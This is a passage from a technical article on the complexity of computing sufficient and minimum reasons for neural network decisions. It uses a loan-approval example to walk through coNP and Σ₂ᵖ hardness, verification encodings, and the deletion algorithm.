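# The complexity of computing minimum sufficient reasons for neural network decisions

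## Sufficient reasons and the two meanings of smallest

A sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to account for the outputs of machine-learning systems, use such sets to explain single decisions. If a journal's screening software rejects a paper, for example, one sufficient reason might be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. In that case, no change to its content could have prevented the rejection. This example comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which examines how hard it is to produce such explanations for different classifiers. In computational complexity theory, how hard a problem is depends on how fast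 the work grows as the input gets larger, and here the input includes the classifier itself. The difficulty varies with the type of classifier and with what is meant by a "smallest" reason, which has two sensible readings.

### Definitions and a running example

For most purposes, we can model a classifier as a function f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} that takes n yes/no features and returns a yes/no answer. Real classifiers often have numerical features and more than two classes, but the Boolean case keeps the definitions simple, and a problem that is hard there is also hard in any more general setting that includes it.

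An input x gives every feature a value, 0 or 1. For a set S of k features, a completion is any full input that agrees with x on S. The features outside S can take any values, so there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ completions, including x itself. The set S is a sufficient reason for x if f(z) = f(x) for every completion z.

Take the function

f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄)

at the input 1111, where all four features equal 1 and f returns 1. One can read f as a lender's rule: approve the loan if the applicant has a guarantor (feature 1), or else if she has a steady income, savings and a clean credit record (features 2, 3 and 4). Our applicant has everything. Feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason, since all eight completions of {1} give the output 1. So is {2,3,4}, which has just two completions, 0111 and 1111. The set {2,3} is not sufficient, because the completion 0110 gives 0: no guarantor and no clean record.

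Nine of the sixteen subsets of the features are sufficient reasons for 1111.

| Size | Sufficient reasons | Those from which no feature can go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | {1} | {1} |
| 2 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | none |
| 3 | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} | {2,3,4} |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} | none |

The last row holds for every classifier. If S contains all the features, the only completion is x itself, so the condition holds trivially. A sufficient reason therefore always exists. Adding features to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient, because each added feature only removes completions. The interesting question is how many features can be removed while keeping the reason sufficient.

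A subset-minimal reason is a sufficient reason that stops being sufficient when any one feature is removed. A minimum reason has the fewest features of all sufficient reasons for that input. In the example, {1} and {2,3,4} are both subset-minimal, but only {1} is minimum. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) makes the same distinction using a version of the example function with one feature fewer. A minimum reason is always subset-minimal, because removing an unnecessary feature would give a smaller reason. But a subset-minimal reason can be much larger than a minimum one. If the AND has n − 1 features instead of three, the two subset-minimal reasons for the all-ones input have sizes 1 and n − 1.

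Subset-minimal reasons can vary much less in size for classifiers trained from data. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican they found 30 subset-minimal reasons, the two shortest of which used nine votes each. Across all the classifier's decisions, subset-minimal reasons used between nine and thirteen votes, so none was more than four votes longer than the smallest reason for the same decision. However, this is only one small classifier, so the result is little evidence about larger ones.

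The number of subset-minimal reasons can also be enormous. In a majority vote over an odd number n of features, all equal to 1, any bare majority of the features fixes the outcome and no smaller set does, so each bare majority is a subset-minimal reason. Bassan and colleagues put the count on the order of 2ⁿ/√n, and for 101 features it is about 2 × 10²⁹. Listing them all and picking the shortest is therefore not a general method.

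The classifier of most concern here is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic feedforward neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. The hidden layers then apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0. The final layer returns 1 if its sum is at least 0, and otherwise 0. An MLP for the running example needs two hidden units,

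h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2),

and an output of 1 exactly when h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ 0. The second unit equals 1 when features 2, 3 and 4 are all 1, and 0 otherwise.

Other kinds of classifier compute the same f. A perceptron, which is a linear classifier with no hidden layer, returns 1 when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3 ≥ 0. A decision tree can test x₁ first and test the other features only if x₁ is 0. The sufficient reasons are identical in all three cases because they depend only on the output for each input. But how hard they are to find depends heavily on how the classifier is represented.

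### Why anyone wants a small reason

The full input is a correct but useless explanation, like telling the applicant that the lender approved her loan because of everything in her application. Barceló and colleagues argue that a reason with fewer fixed features carries more information about the decision. The running example supports this, since {1} determines the output for eight of the sixteen possible inputs and {2,3,4} for two.

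*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a neural network that classifies 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits as zeros or ones. For one correctly classified zero, three white pixels out of 256 formed a sufficient reason. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a zero, even if it looks nothing like a digit, so such a short reason reveals as much about the network as about the picture.

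Another argument for small explanations is that people find them easier to understand. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe this as generally accepted rather than as their own finding.

None of this quite shows that a reason should be minimum rather than just free of surplus features. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Barceló and colleagues said it was unclear why a sufficient reason would need to be minimum. The loan example partly supports this objection. If an applicant's guarantor is about to withdraw, {1} is of no use to her, but {2,3,4} shows that the approval would stand anyway. The case for a minimum reason is strongest when someone has to read a single reason and the subset-minimal ones differ greatly in length.

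### One idea under several names

Logicians had the concept long before machine learning researchers did. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a formula is a partial assignment that makes the formula true whatever values the remaining variables take. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any variable's value is removed from it. In 1952, W. V. Quine based a method for simplifying formulas on prime implicants. The prime implicants of f are "x₁ = 1" and "x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 1", which are the two subset-minimal reasons for 1111.

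A reason is an implicant that matches the input at hand. For a decision with output 0, it must be an implicant of the negated formula. At 0000 the lender refuses the loan, and {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} are each subset-minimal reasons, since each combines the lack of a guarantor with one of the three other failings. At 0011 only {1,2} remains, because features 3 and 4 now count in the applicant's favor. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define reasons this way in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* and prove that every decision has at least one such reason.

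In the theory of Boolean functions, a certificate is a set of input values that determines the output. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this is the same thing as a sufficient reason, and complained that such duplicate terms hold research back.

Two groups brought the idea into machine learning in 2018. Shih and colleagues worked on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and answer yes if it exceeds a threshold. They converted such a classifier into a decision diagram with the same outputs and used the diagram to find what they called PI-explanations, short for "prime implicant". Later that year, Ignatiev and colleagues proposed a method for any classifier that one can write as a set of constraints, and tried it on neural networks. Their paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, credits the earlier work as a first step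 towards explanations with guarantees, but objects that the converted diagram can be exponentially large and that the method serves only one family of classifiers. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) nevertheless describes the second line of work as independent of the first.

Their own term, abductive explanation, comes from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observed fact. Here the observed fact is the classifier's output, the hypotheses are statements such as "feature 2 equals 1", and the encoded classifier is the background theory. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a recent dispute over how well this fits older logical accounts of abduction, and defends the connection.

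Papers differ on whether a sufficient reason must be minimal. Darwiche and Hirth introduced "sufficient reason" as a name for PI-explanations, so their sufficient reasons are subset-minimal by definition. Barceló and colleagues use the term for any set that fixes the output, which is the sense used here. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds the word "weak" when the set need not be minimal.

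| Term in the literature | Where it occurs | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| implicant | Boolean logic | sufficient reason |
| certificate | theory of Boolean functions | sufficient reason |
| sufficient reason | Barceló and colleagues | sufficient reason |
| weak abductive explanation (weak AXp) | *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* | sufficient reason |
| prime implicant | Boolean logic | subset-minimal reason |
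| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | subset-minimal reason |
| sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | subset-minimal reason |
| abductive explanation (AXp) | *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* | subset-minimal reason |
| cardinality-minimal explanation | Ignatiev and colleagues | minimum reason |
| cardinally minimal sufficient reason | Bassan and colleagues | minimum reason |

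Shih and colleagues introduce PI-explanations as the "smallest subset" of features that makes the rest irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only subset-minimality. The same paper also has a "minimum-cardinality explanation", a different notion that keeps as few features as possible at 1 and sets the others to 0 instead of leaving them free.

### The complexity classes, through questions about the example

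Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. A problem here is a question asked about every classifier of some type, with any number of features. Any question about our four-feature f is easy, because we can try all 16 inputs. Doing the same for the 256-pixel images would take 2²⁵⁶ evaluations, roughly 10⁷⁷. Each question below covers an unlimited family of cases, and its class describes how the resources needed for the worst cases grow with the number of features, n.

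To find what f returns on 1111, we evaluate the formula or run the network once. The number of steps grows modestly with the size of the classifier. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input.

*Can the output change if only features 2 and 3 stay fixed?* The answer is yes, because the network outputs 0 on the completion 0110. Finding such a completion might take a long search in a large network, but checking one takes only one evaluation. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly in this way.

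*Is {2,3} a sufficient reason?* This reverses the previous question, so now a no-answer has a short proof, in this case the counterexample 0110. Problems of this kind make up the class coNP. Yes-answers are harder to prove. The formula makes it obvious that {1} is sufficient, because x₁ = 1 makes the OR true, but a large network is given as numerical weights, and nobody knows a general way to prove sufficiency that is always short.

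An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers a hard question in one step. For example, an NP oracle given f, the input 1111 and the set {1} can determine in one step that no completion has output 0. Theorists use oracles to study how hard a problem would remain if another problem could be solved instantly. Ignatiev and colleagues use "oracle" for a practical counterpart, a constraint solver, which is a program that searches for a solution to a system of logical or arithmetical conditions. Such programs are often fast, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

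*Is there a sufficient reason for 1111 with at most one feature?* The answer is yes, because there is a set S with at most one feature, namely {1}, such that f(z) = 1 for all completions z of S. This set is short, but it does not count as a short proof, because checking it means answering a coNP question. With an NP oracle, the check takes one step. Problems of the form "there is a choice such that for all responses a quickly checkable condition holds" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"). Barceló and colleagues define this class as the problems one could solve in NP if each NP question took a single step.

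NP and coNP form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Σ₂ᵖ belongs to the second. Higher levels add more alternations between "there is" and "for all". P is contained in NP, and NP is contained in Σ₂ᵖ. Most researchers believe that each of these classes is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. Every claim here that a problem is intractable depends on that belief.

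To check whether {2} is a sufficient reason for 1111, we set x₂ = 1 in the formula, which leaves x₁ OR (x₃ AND x₄). The set {2} is sufficient exactly when this shorter formula is true under every assignment. The formula is false when all three variables are 0, so {2} is not sufficient. This substitution is an example of a reduction, a quick translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. A fast method for the second problem also gives a fast method for the first, so the second is at least as hard. The reduction here puts an upper limit on the difficulty of checking reasons for formulas. Showing that an explanation problem is hard requires a reduction in the other direction, from a known hard problem to the explanation problem.

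Asking whether any assignment makes f false is a case of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a given formula, here the negation of f, can be true. SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Completeness for coNP and Σ₂ᵖ is defined in the same way. The difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ matters in practice because engineers have spent decades improving SAT solvers, and one can translate any NP-complete problem into a single SAT instance of reasonable size. No such translation exists for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal.

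### The three tasks

The classes above consist of yes/no problems, but finding a minimum reason means producing a set of features. The usual remedy is to add a number k to the input and ask whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features. The answers still determine the minimum size. For 1111, the answer is no at k = 0, because with no features fixed the input could be 0000, which gives 0. The answer is yes at k = 1, so the minimum size is 1. With n features, the answer is always yes at k = n, and once it is yes it stays yes for larger k, so repeatedly halving the range finds the minimum size. For 256 pixels, nine questions are enough. Conversely, anyone who has a minimum reason can answer the question for every k by counting its features, so if the yes/no version is hard, finding a minimum reason is hard too.

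That gives three tasks, each starting from a classifier f and an input x.

1. The sufficiency check: given a set S of features, decide whether S is a sufficient reason for x. For MLPs this is coNP-complete.
2. Finding a subset-minimal reason: output any sufficient reason for x from which no feature can go. On 1111 both {1} and {2,3,4} are correct outputs. One call to an oracle per feature is enough.
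3. Finding a minimum reason: given k, decide whether x has a sufficient reason with at most k features. On 1111 with k = 2 the answer is yes, and only because of feature 1. For MLPs this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

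## Checking whether a set of features is sufficient

Any method that looks for a small reason must confirm that a candidate set of features is sufficient. This check is coNP-complete for MLPs. Barceló and colleagues call this result easy, and their proof takes only a few lines once they have shown that a ReLU network can simulate any logic circuit.

### One completion is enough for a refutation

The network for the loan example had two hidden units, but the first only copied x₁. If we let x₁ go straight to the output, one hidden unit is left:

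h = relu(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2), output = step(x₁ + h − 1).

Here relu is the ReLU function and step is the final yes/no rule, with step(0) = 1.

To check whether {1} is sufficient for the input 1111, we fix x₁ = 1. The output is then step(h). Since h is never negative, the network returns 1 whatever the other three features are, so {1} is sufficient.

For {2,3}, set x₂ = x₃ = 1. Four completions remain.

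| Completion | h | x₁ + h − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows that {2,3} is not sufficient. Someone who already knew about 0110 could have shown this by running the network once, on that input.

The same holds for any MLP. A completion is a list of n bits, and evaluating the network on it takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Barceló and colleagues require the weights and biases to be rational numbers and count their digits as part of the network's size, so the evaluation takes polynomial time even if some weights have many digits. If a set of features is not sufficient, a completion that changes the network's decision is therefore a short proof of this, which puts the check in coNP.

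Confirming that a set is sufficient is harder than showing that it isn't. We could easily confirm that {1} is sufficient because the network has one hidden unit and convenient weights. Otherwise, the obvious method is to try every completion, and the number of completions grows as the set gets smaller. For the three white pixels that fix the output of the digit network described earlier, there are 2²⁵³ completions, or about 10⁷⁶.

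### ReLU networks can imitate logic circuits

To show that no fast method exists (unless P = NP), we translate a known hard problem into a sufficiency check. The known hard problems are about logical formulas, so we first turn a formula into a network. In a lemma, Barceló and colleagues show how to convert any Boolean circuit, in polynomial time, into an MLP that returns the same output on every 0/1 input. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of NOT, AND and OR gates in which one gate's output can feed several others, and every formula is also a circuit.

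The construction replaces each gate with ReLU units:

- NOT x becomes relu(1 − x), which is 1 for x = 0 and 0 for x = 1.
- The AND of m inputs becomes relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)). If all the inputs are 1, the sum is m and the unit returns 1. If any input is 0, the sum is at most m − 1 and the unit returns 0.
- OR needs no unit of its own. By De Morgan's laws, "x OR y" is the same as "NOT (NOT x AND NOT y)", so one can build it from the other two gates.

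Each unit receives zeros and ones and returns a zero or a one, so the units can be chained without errors building up.

A gate in a circuit can take input from any earlier gate, but each layer of an MLP receives only the outputs of the layer before it. If a signal has to skip layers, the construction passes it through identity units, relu(x), which leave a 0 or 1 unchanged. Units in neighbouring layers that are not connected in the circuit get a connection weight of 0.

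The output unit also needs adjusting, because an MLP classifier ends with the step function and step(0) = 1, so applying it directly to the circuit's result x would always give 1. Barceló and colleagues instead use step(2x − 1), which is step(1) = 1 for x = 1 and step(−1) = 0 for x = 0.

Applied mechanically to the loan rule, x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄), the recipe gives the following network.

| Layer | Units | Role | Values on 0110 |
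|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = relu(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) | AND | 0 |
| 1 | b = relu(1 − x₁) | NOT x₁ | 1 |
| 2 | c = relu(1 − a) | NOT a | 1 |
| 2 | d = relu(b) | identity, to keep b in step with c | 1 |
| 3 | e = relu(c + d − 1) | AND | 1 |
| 4 | g = relu(1 − e) | NOT e | 0 |
| output | step(2g − 1) | final answer | 0 |

This translation is clumsier than our one-unit version, but a general translation only has to be correct and reasonably small. The number of extra units is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. The weights are all −1, 0, 1 or 2, so any hardness that follows from the lemma does not depend on weights with many digits.

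### From tautologies to the empty set

A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is a standard coNP-complete problem, because a formula is a tautology exactly when no assignment satisfies its negation.

Barceló and colleagues reduce the problem of deciding whether a formula is a tautology to the sufficiency check. Given a formula F with n variables, they build an equivalent MLP and run it on any one input, such as the one with all features at 0. If the output is 0, F is false under that assignment and is not a tautology. If the output is 1, they check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output. With no features fixed, all 2ⁿ inputs are completions, so the empty set is sufficient exactly when the network always returns 1, which means that F is a tautology.

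Consider the formula

(x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂.

A compact network for the formula has one hidden unit, u = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output step(u − x₁ − x₂ + 1). The sum inside the step function is 1 on 00 and 0 on the three other inputs, so the network always returns 1. The empty set is therefore sufficient, and the formula is a tautology. If we delete "OR NOT x₂", the output unit becomes step(u − x₁). This network still returns 1 on 00, but on the completion 10 the sum is −1 and the output is 0. The empty set is therefore not sufficient, and the shorter formula is not a tautology.

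A fast sufficiency check for MLPs would thus give a fast test for tautologies. Since the check is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete. The reduction uses only the empty set of features, so even deciding whether a network's output ever changes is hard.

Barceló and colleagues observe that their hardness results for MLPs also hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. The sufficiency check is already hard with one hidden layer. Suppose the formula is an OR of several ANDs, as in both of our examples. Each AND takes one hidden unit, with 1 − x in place of x for a negated variable, and the output unit adds up the results and subtracts 1. The tautology problem remains coNP-complete for formulas of this shape. Perceptrons, which have no hidden layer, can be checked in linear time, as can decision trees.

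### Real-valued features and network verification

Most networks take real numbers rather than bits as input. A sensor reading or the brightness of a pixel might be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a set of features can be completed in infinitely many ways. The question is still whether the other features can change the output when the features in S are held at their values.

This is a case of neural network verification, the problem of proving that a network behaves as required on a whole region of inputs. A verification query consists of a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and the task is to determine whether some input satisfies them all. To check {2,3} in the loan network, the input constraints are x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and a range of 0 to 1 for x₁ and x₄. The output constraint is the result we hope to rule out, x₁ + h − 1 < 0. The values x₁ = 0.2 and x₄ = 0.3 satisfy these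 constraints, giving −0.5, so {2,3} is still not sufficient. The set {1} is still sufficient because h cannot be negative for real-valued inputs either.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave the original proof that such queries are NP-complete for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*. To show membership in NP, they argued that one can guess an input, run the network and check the constraints. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that a real number can have infinitely many digits, and the proof didn't guarantee that a suitable input would be short enough to write down. This problem doesn't arise for Boolean features, because a completion is n bits.

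Their repair was to guess something else. Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, returning 0. Once we have guessed the state of every unit, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can find a solution, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. The loan network has one ReLU, so there are two cases to consider for {1}:

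- If the unit is active, h = x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2 and this must be at least 0. With x₁ = 1, the smallest possible value of x₁ + h − 1 is 0.
- If the unit is inactive, h = 0 and x₁ + h − 1 is exactly 0.

Neither case allows a negative value, so {1} is sufficient. With N units there are up to 2ᴺ cases. Sälzer and Lange concluded that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, however many features the network has. In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also showed that whenever a suitable input exists, there is one with a polynomial number of digits. This supplies the step missing from the argument in *Reluplex*, so that argument works.

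The hardness half of the original proof also had a flaw, in the part meant to make real-valued features behave like truth values. Sälzer and Lange replaced that part with one that works. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, even if the features are only required to lie between 0 and 1. It also remains hard if every weight and bias is one of three numbers, a negative number, zero and a positive number. They conclude that we are unlikely to find a practically useful class of networks that is easy to verify.

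### Why some papers say NP-complete

The same task is called coNP-complete in one of these literatures and NP-complete in the other because the yes-or-no question is reversed. Barceló and colleagues ask whether all completions give the same output. A counterexample proves that the answer is no, so their problem is coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues ask whether some input violates the desired property, so a counterexample proves that the answer is yes, and the problem is NP-complete.

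Some papers mix the two conventions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification query so that the answer is "no" if a violating input exists and "yes" otherwise, but then calls the sufficiency check NP-complete, citing *Reluplex*. Under this definition, the check should be coNP-complete.

This distinction makes no difference to someone running a solver, because one run either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists, which answers both questions. In complexity theory, however, the two labels are interchangeable only if NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. The distinction matters when the check is part of a larger question, such as the search for a minimum reason.

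### How a solver receives the query

Ignatiev and colleagues check sufficiency with general-purpose solvers, including mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers. A MILP solver maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, but the ReLU follows one rule for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so the encoding adds a variable that records which rule applies.

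Take the hidden unit of the loan network, with every feature between 0 and 1. We split its input into a positive part h and a negative part s:

x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2 = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0.

On their own, these constraints allow too much. If the left side is −1, the correct values are h = 0 and s = 1, but h = 5 and s = 6 also fit. We need to force one of the two parts to be 0, which is the job of a binary variable z:

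h ≤ 1 − z, s ≤ 2z, z = 0 or 1.

If z = 0, the unit is active, s must be 0, and h equals the weighted sum. If z = 1, the unit is inactive and h must be 0. The coefficients 1 and 2 come from the bounds on the left side, which is at most 1 and at least −2.

To check a set of features for the approved application 1111, we fix the features in the set and use the solver to minimize x₁ + h − 1. The set is sufficient exactly when this minimum is at least 0.

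- For {1}, the expression reduces to h, whose minimum is 0. The set is sufficient.
- For {2,3}, the first equation becomes x₄ = h − s. The solver can choose x₁ = 0, x₄ = 0 and h = 0, which gives −1. The set is not sufficient, and the solution contains the counterexample 0110.

For a refusal, we instead ask whether the expression can reach 0. Take the set {1,2} at the input 0000. With x₁ = x₂ = 0, the first equation becomes x₃ + x₄ − 2 = h − s. The left side is never positive, so h must be 0 and the expression is −1. The refusal therefore stands whatever the applicant's savings and credit record are. Without the binary variable, the solver could set h = 1 and s = 3 − x₃ − x₄, reach 0 and report a false counterexample.

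This version of the encoding needs upper and lower limits on the input of every ReLU. Sälzer and Lange note that such limits are guaranteed to exist only if each feature has a bounded range. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid the need for limits by using the indicator constraints "if z = 1 then h ≤ 0" and "if z = 0 then s ≤ 0", which many MILP solvers accept directly. Both encodings need N binary variables for a network with N hidden units, one for each active-or-inactive choice in Sälzer and Lange's proof.

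### Avoiding most of the cases

A solver that tried all 2ᴺ combinations would be practical only for the smallest networks. It can sometimes skip the search by calculating the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a small two-class network and the input (0, 1, 1), fixing features 2 and 3 and letting feature 1 vary between 0 and 1. The score for class 2 then lies between 46 and 55, and the score for class 1 between 15 and 22. Class 2 always scores higher, so features 2 and 3 are a sufficient reason.

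Ranges of this kind can be too wide to settle the question. In the tautology network above, u, x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Treating them as independent gives a range of −1 to 2 for u − x₁ − x₂ + 1, which leaves open whether the output can be 0. The value −1 is impossible because it requires x₁ = x₂ = 1 and u = 0, but u is 1 when x₁ = x₂ = 1. We can settle the question by considering the two states of the unit separately. If the unit is active, the expression is exactly 0. If it is inactive, the expression is 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0 because the unit is inactive only when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. An inconclusive range therefore proves nothing about the set of features, and an exact answer may still require case splits.

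Katz and colleagues designed their solver, Reluplex, to put off these case splits for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and correcting them as it runs. They tested it on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Reluplex solved all eight of the simpler properties used for comparison, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three within a second each and timed out on the other five. Judging by its logs, it timed out whenever it needed case splits and was quick otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues found MILP solvers fast enough for many of their checks, but their networks had only 10 to 20 hidden units.

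Reluplex took much longer on harder properties. One was that the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" stays below a certain threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds, or about 2.7 hours per network, and timed out on four more. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far below the worst case of 300.

Another of their experiments tested whether a network keeps the same answer when every feature can move by at most δ from its value in a given input. This is a sufficiency check for the empty set, with the free features limited to that range. For one of the five inputs they tried, proving that the answer stays the same took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at δ = 0.1. For another input, Reluplex found a counterexample at δ = 0.1 in 135 seconds.

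Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, but Bassan, Elboher and colleagues still described scalability as a major challenge in 2025.

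## Finding a subset-minimal reason by deleting features

Given a sufficiency check, the obvious way to find a small reason is to start with all the features and discard any that can be removed while the rest remain sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for neural networks in 2018, one feature at a time, and later systems are mostly attempts to do it faster. The result is always subset-minimal, but it may be much larger than a minimum reason.

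### One pass through the features

The deletion algorithm takes a classifier, an input and an order in which to try the n features.

1. Let S be the set of all n features.
2. Take the next feature and check whether S without it is still a sufficient reason.
3. If so, remove the feature from S, which frees it to take any value from then on. If not, keep it.
4. Return S once every feature has had one turn.

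Here are two runs on the loan rule, x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄), for the applicant 1111.

| Order | Feature tried | Set to check | Result | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | {1,2,3} | sufficient | {1,2,3} |
| | 3 | {1,2} | sufficient | {1,2} |
| | 2 | {1} | sufficient | {1} |
| | 1 | empty set | fails on 0000 | {1} |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | {2,3,4} | sufficient | {2,3,4} |
| | 2 | {3,4} | fails on 0011 | {2,3,4} |
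| | 3 | {2,4} | fails on 0101 | {2,3,4} |
| | 4 | {2,3} | fails on 0110 | {2,3,4} |

The algorithm may keep a feature while S is still large and later delete many others. Is the kept feature still necessary at the end, or could a single pass leave unnecessary features in S?

A feature that the algorithm keeps cannot become removable later, because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. Suppose the algorithm kept feature i when S was equal to some set T. Then T without i was not sufficient. The final S is contained in T, so S without i is contained in T without i. If S without i were sufficient, T without i would be too, which is false. Feature i therefore cannot be removed from the final S.

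The same argument shows that removing several features from S at once can't leave a sufficient set. If a smaller set R inside S were sufficient, we could pick a feature i in S but not in R. Then S without i would contain R, so it would also be sufficient, but we have just seen that it isn't.

A counterexample found early in a run stays valid until the end. In the second run, the algorithm keeps feature 2 because of 0011, which is a completion of {3,4}. If it had later removed feature 3, it still could not have removed feature 2, because 0011 is also a completion of {4}.

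### The order determines which reason comes out

The algorithm can return any subset-minimal reason M if it tries the features in the right order. Suppose it tries the features outside M first. Every set it checks still contains M and is therefore sufficient, so it removes all of these features. It then tries the features of M and keeps each one, because M is subset-minimal. A minimum reason is also subset-minimal, so some order leads to one in only n checks, but for MLPs nobody knows a fast way to find such an order.

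In the loan example, the result depends only on which feature the algorithm tries to delete first. If it starts with feature 1, it deletes that feature and must keep the other three. If it starts with any other feature, it deletes that one, the AND is no longer guaranteed to hold, and feature 1 has to stay. Of the 24 possible orders, the six that start with feature 1 end at {2,3,4} and the other 18 end at {1}.

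With n − 1 features in the AND, these two results have sizes n − 1 and 1, and no classifier can have a wider gap between a subset-minimal reason and a minimum one. If the set of all n features is subset-minimal, no smaller set is sufficient, so it is also the minimum reason. If the minimum reason is the empty set, it is the only subset-minimal one. So if the two sizes differ, both must be between 1 and n − 1.

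A random order would usually give the short reason here, but not in general. Suppose that a lender approves an application if it has both a guarantor and collateral, or if it meets at least 10 of 100 minor criteria. For an applicant who has everything, the minimum reason is the guarantor and the collateral. The algorithm finds it only if it tries deleting 91 of the minor criteria before either of these two, because until then at least ten minor criteria are still fixed and guarantee approval on their own. In a random order, this happens about 1% of the time, and otherwise the result has ten features.

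Practical systems choose the order with a heuristic. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, free each feature on its own and compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the gap between the winning class's score and the highest score of any other class. They then try deleting features in decreasing order of this bound, because a feature that barely reduces the margin is more likely to be removable.

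The loan network shows the limits of scoring features one at a time. Its margin is x₁ + h − 1, where h = relu(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2). On 1111 the margin is 1, and freeing any one feature can reduce it to 0. All four features therefore tie, so the heuristic gives no reason to avoid starting with feature 1.

De Palma and colleagues compared the effect of several orders on trained networks, and none was best in every case. In their experiments a free pixel could move only by a small amount ε from its value in the image, so their reasons guarantee less than the definition used here requires. For a network with 100 ReLU units that classified images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), the reasons averaged 852 pixels with the order used by an earlier system, VeriX, and 287 with the order chosen by De Palma and colleagues. On handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, De Palma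 and colleagues' ordering method gave 102 pixels, while the order used by VeriX's successor, VeriX+, gave 77. A version of De Palma and colleagues' score that takes less computation, based on simple interval bounds, gave 83.

### How hard the task is

The algorithm makes n sufficiency checks, so with an NP oracle it takes polynomial time. Ignatiev and colleagues' method for finding a minimum reason makes exponentially many oracle calls in the worst case, and they considered subset-minimal reasons more relevant in practice.

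Without an oracle, even finding a subset-minimal reason is intractable in the worst case. If a network returns the same output on every input, the empty set is a sufficient reason for each of its decisions. Any larger set contains a feature we could remove, so the empty set is the only subset-minimal reason.

Finding a subset-minimal reason is therefore at least as hard as recognising tautologies, by nearly the same reduction as for the sufficiency check. If a formula's network outputs 1 on some input, the formula is a tautology exactly when the subset-minimal reason we find for that output is empty.

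For the tautology (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂, the deletion algorithm frees both features at the input 00, so it returns the empty set. Without "OR NOT x₂", it returns {1}.

A fast method that always works, whether by deletion or otherwise, therefore exists only if P = NP.

### Confirming that a reason is subset-minimal

Suppose that someone gives us the set {2,3,4} for the input 1111 and claims that it is subset-minimal. To confirm this, we have to establish two things:

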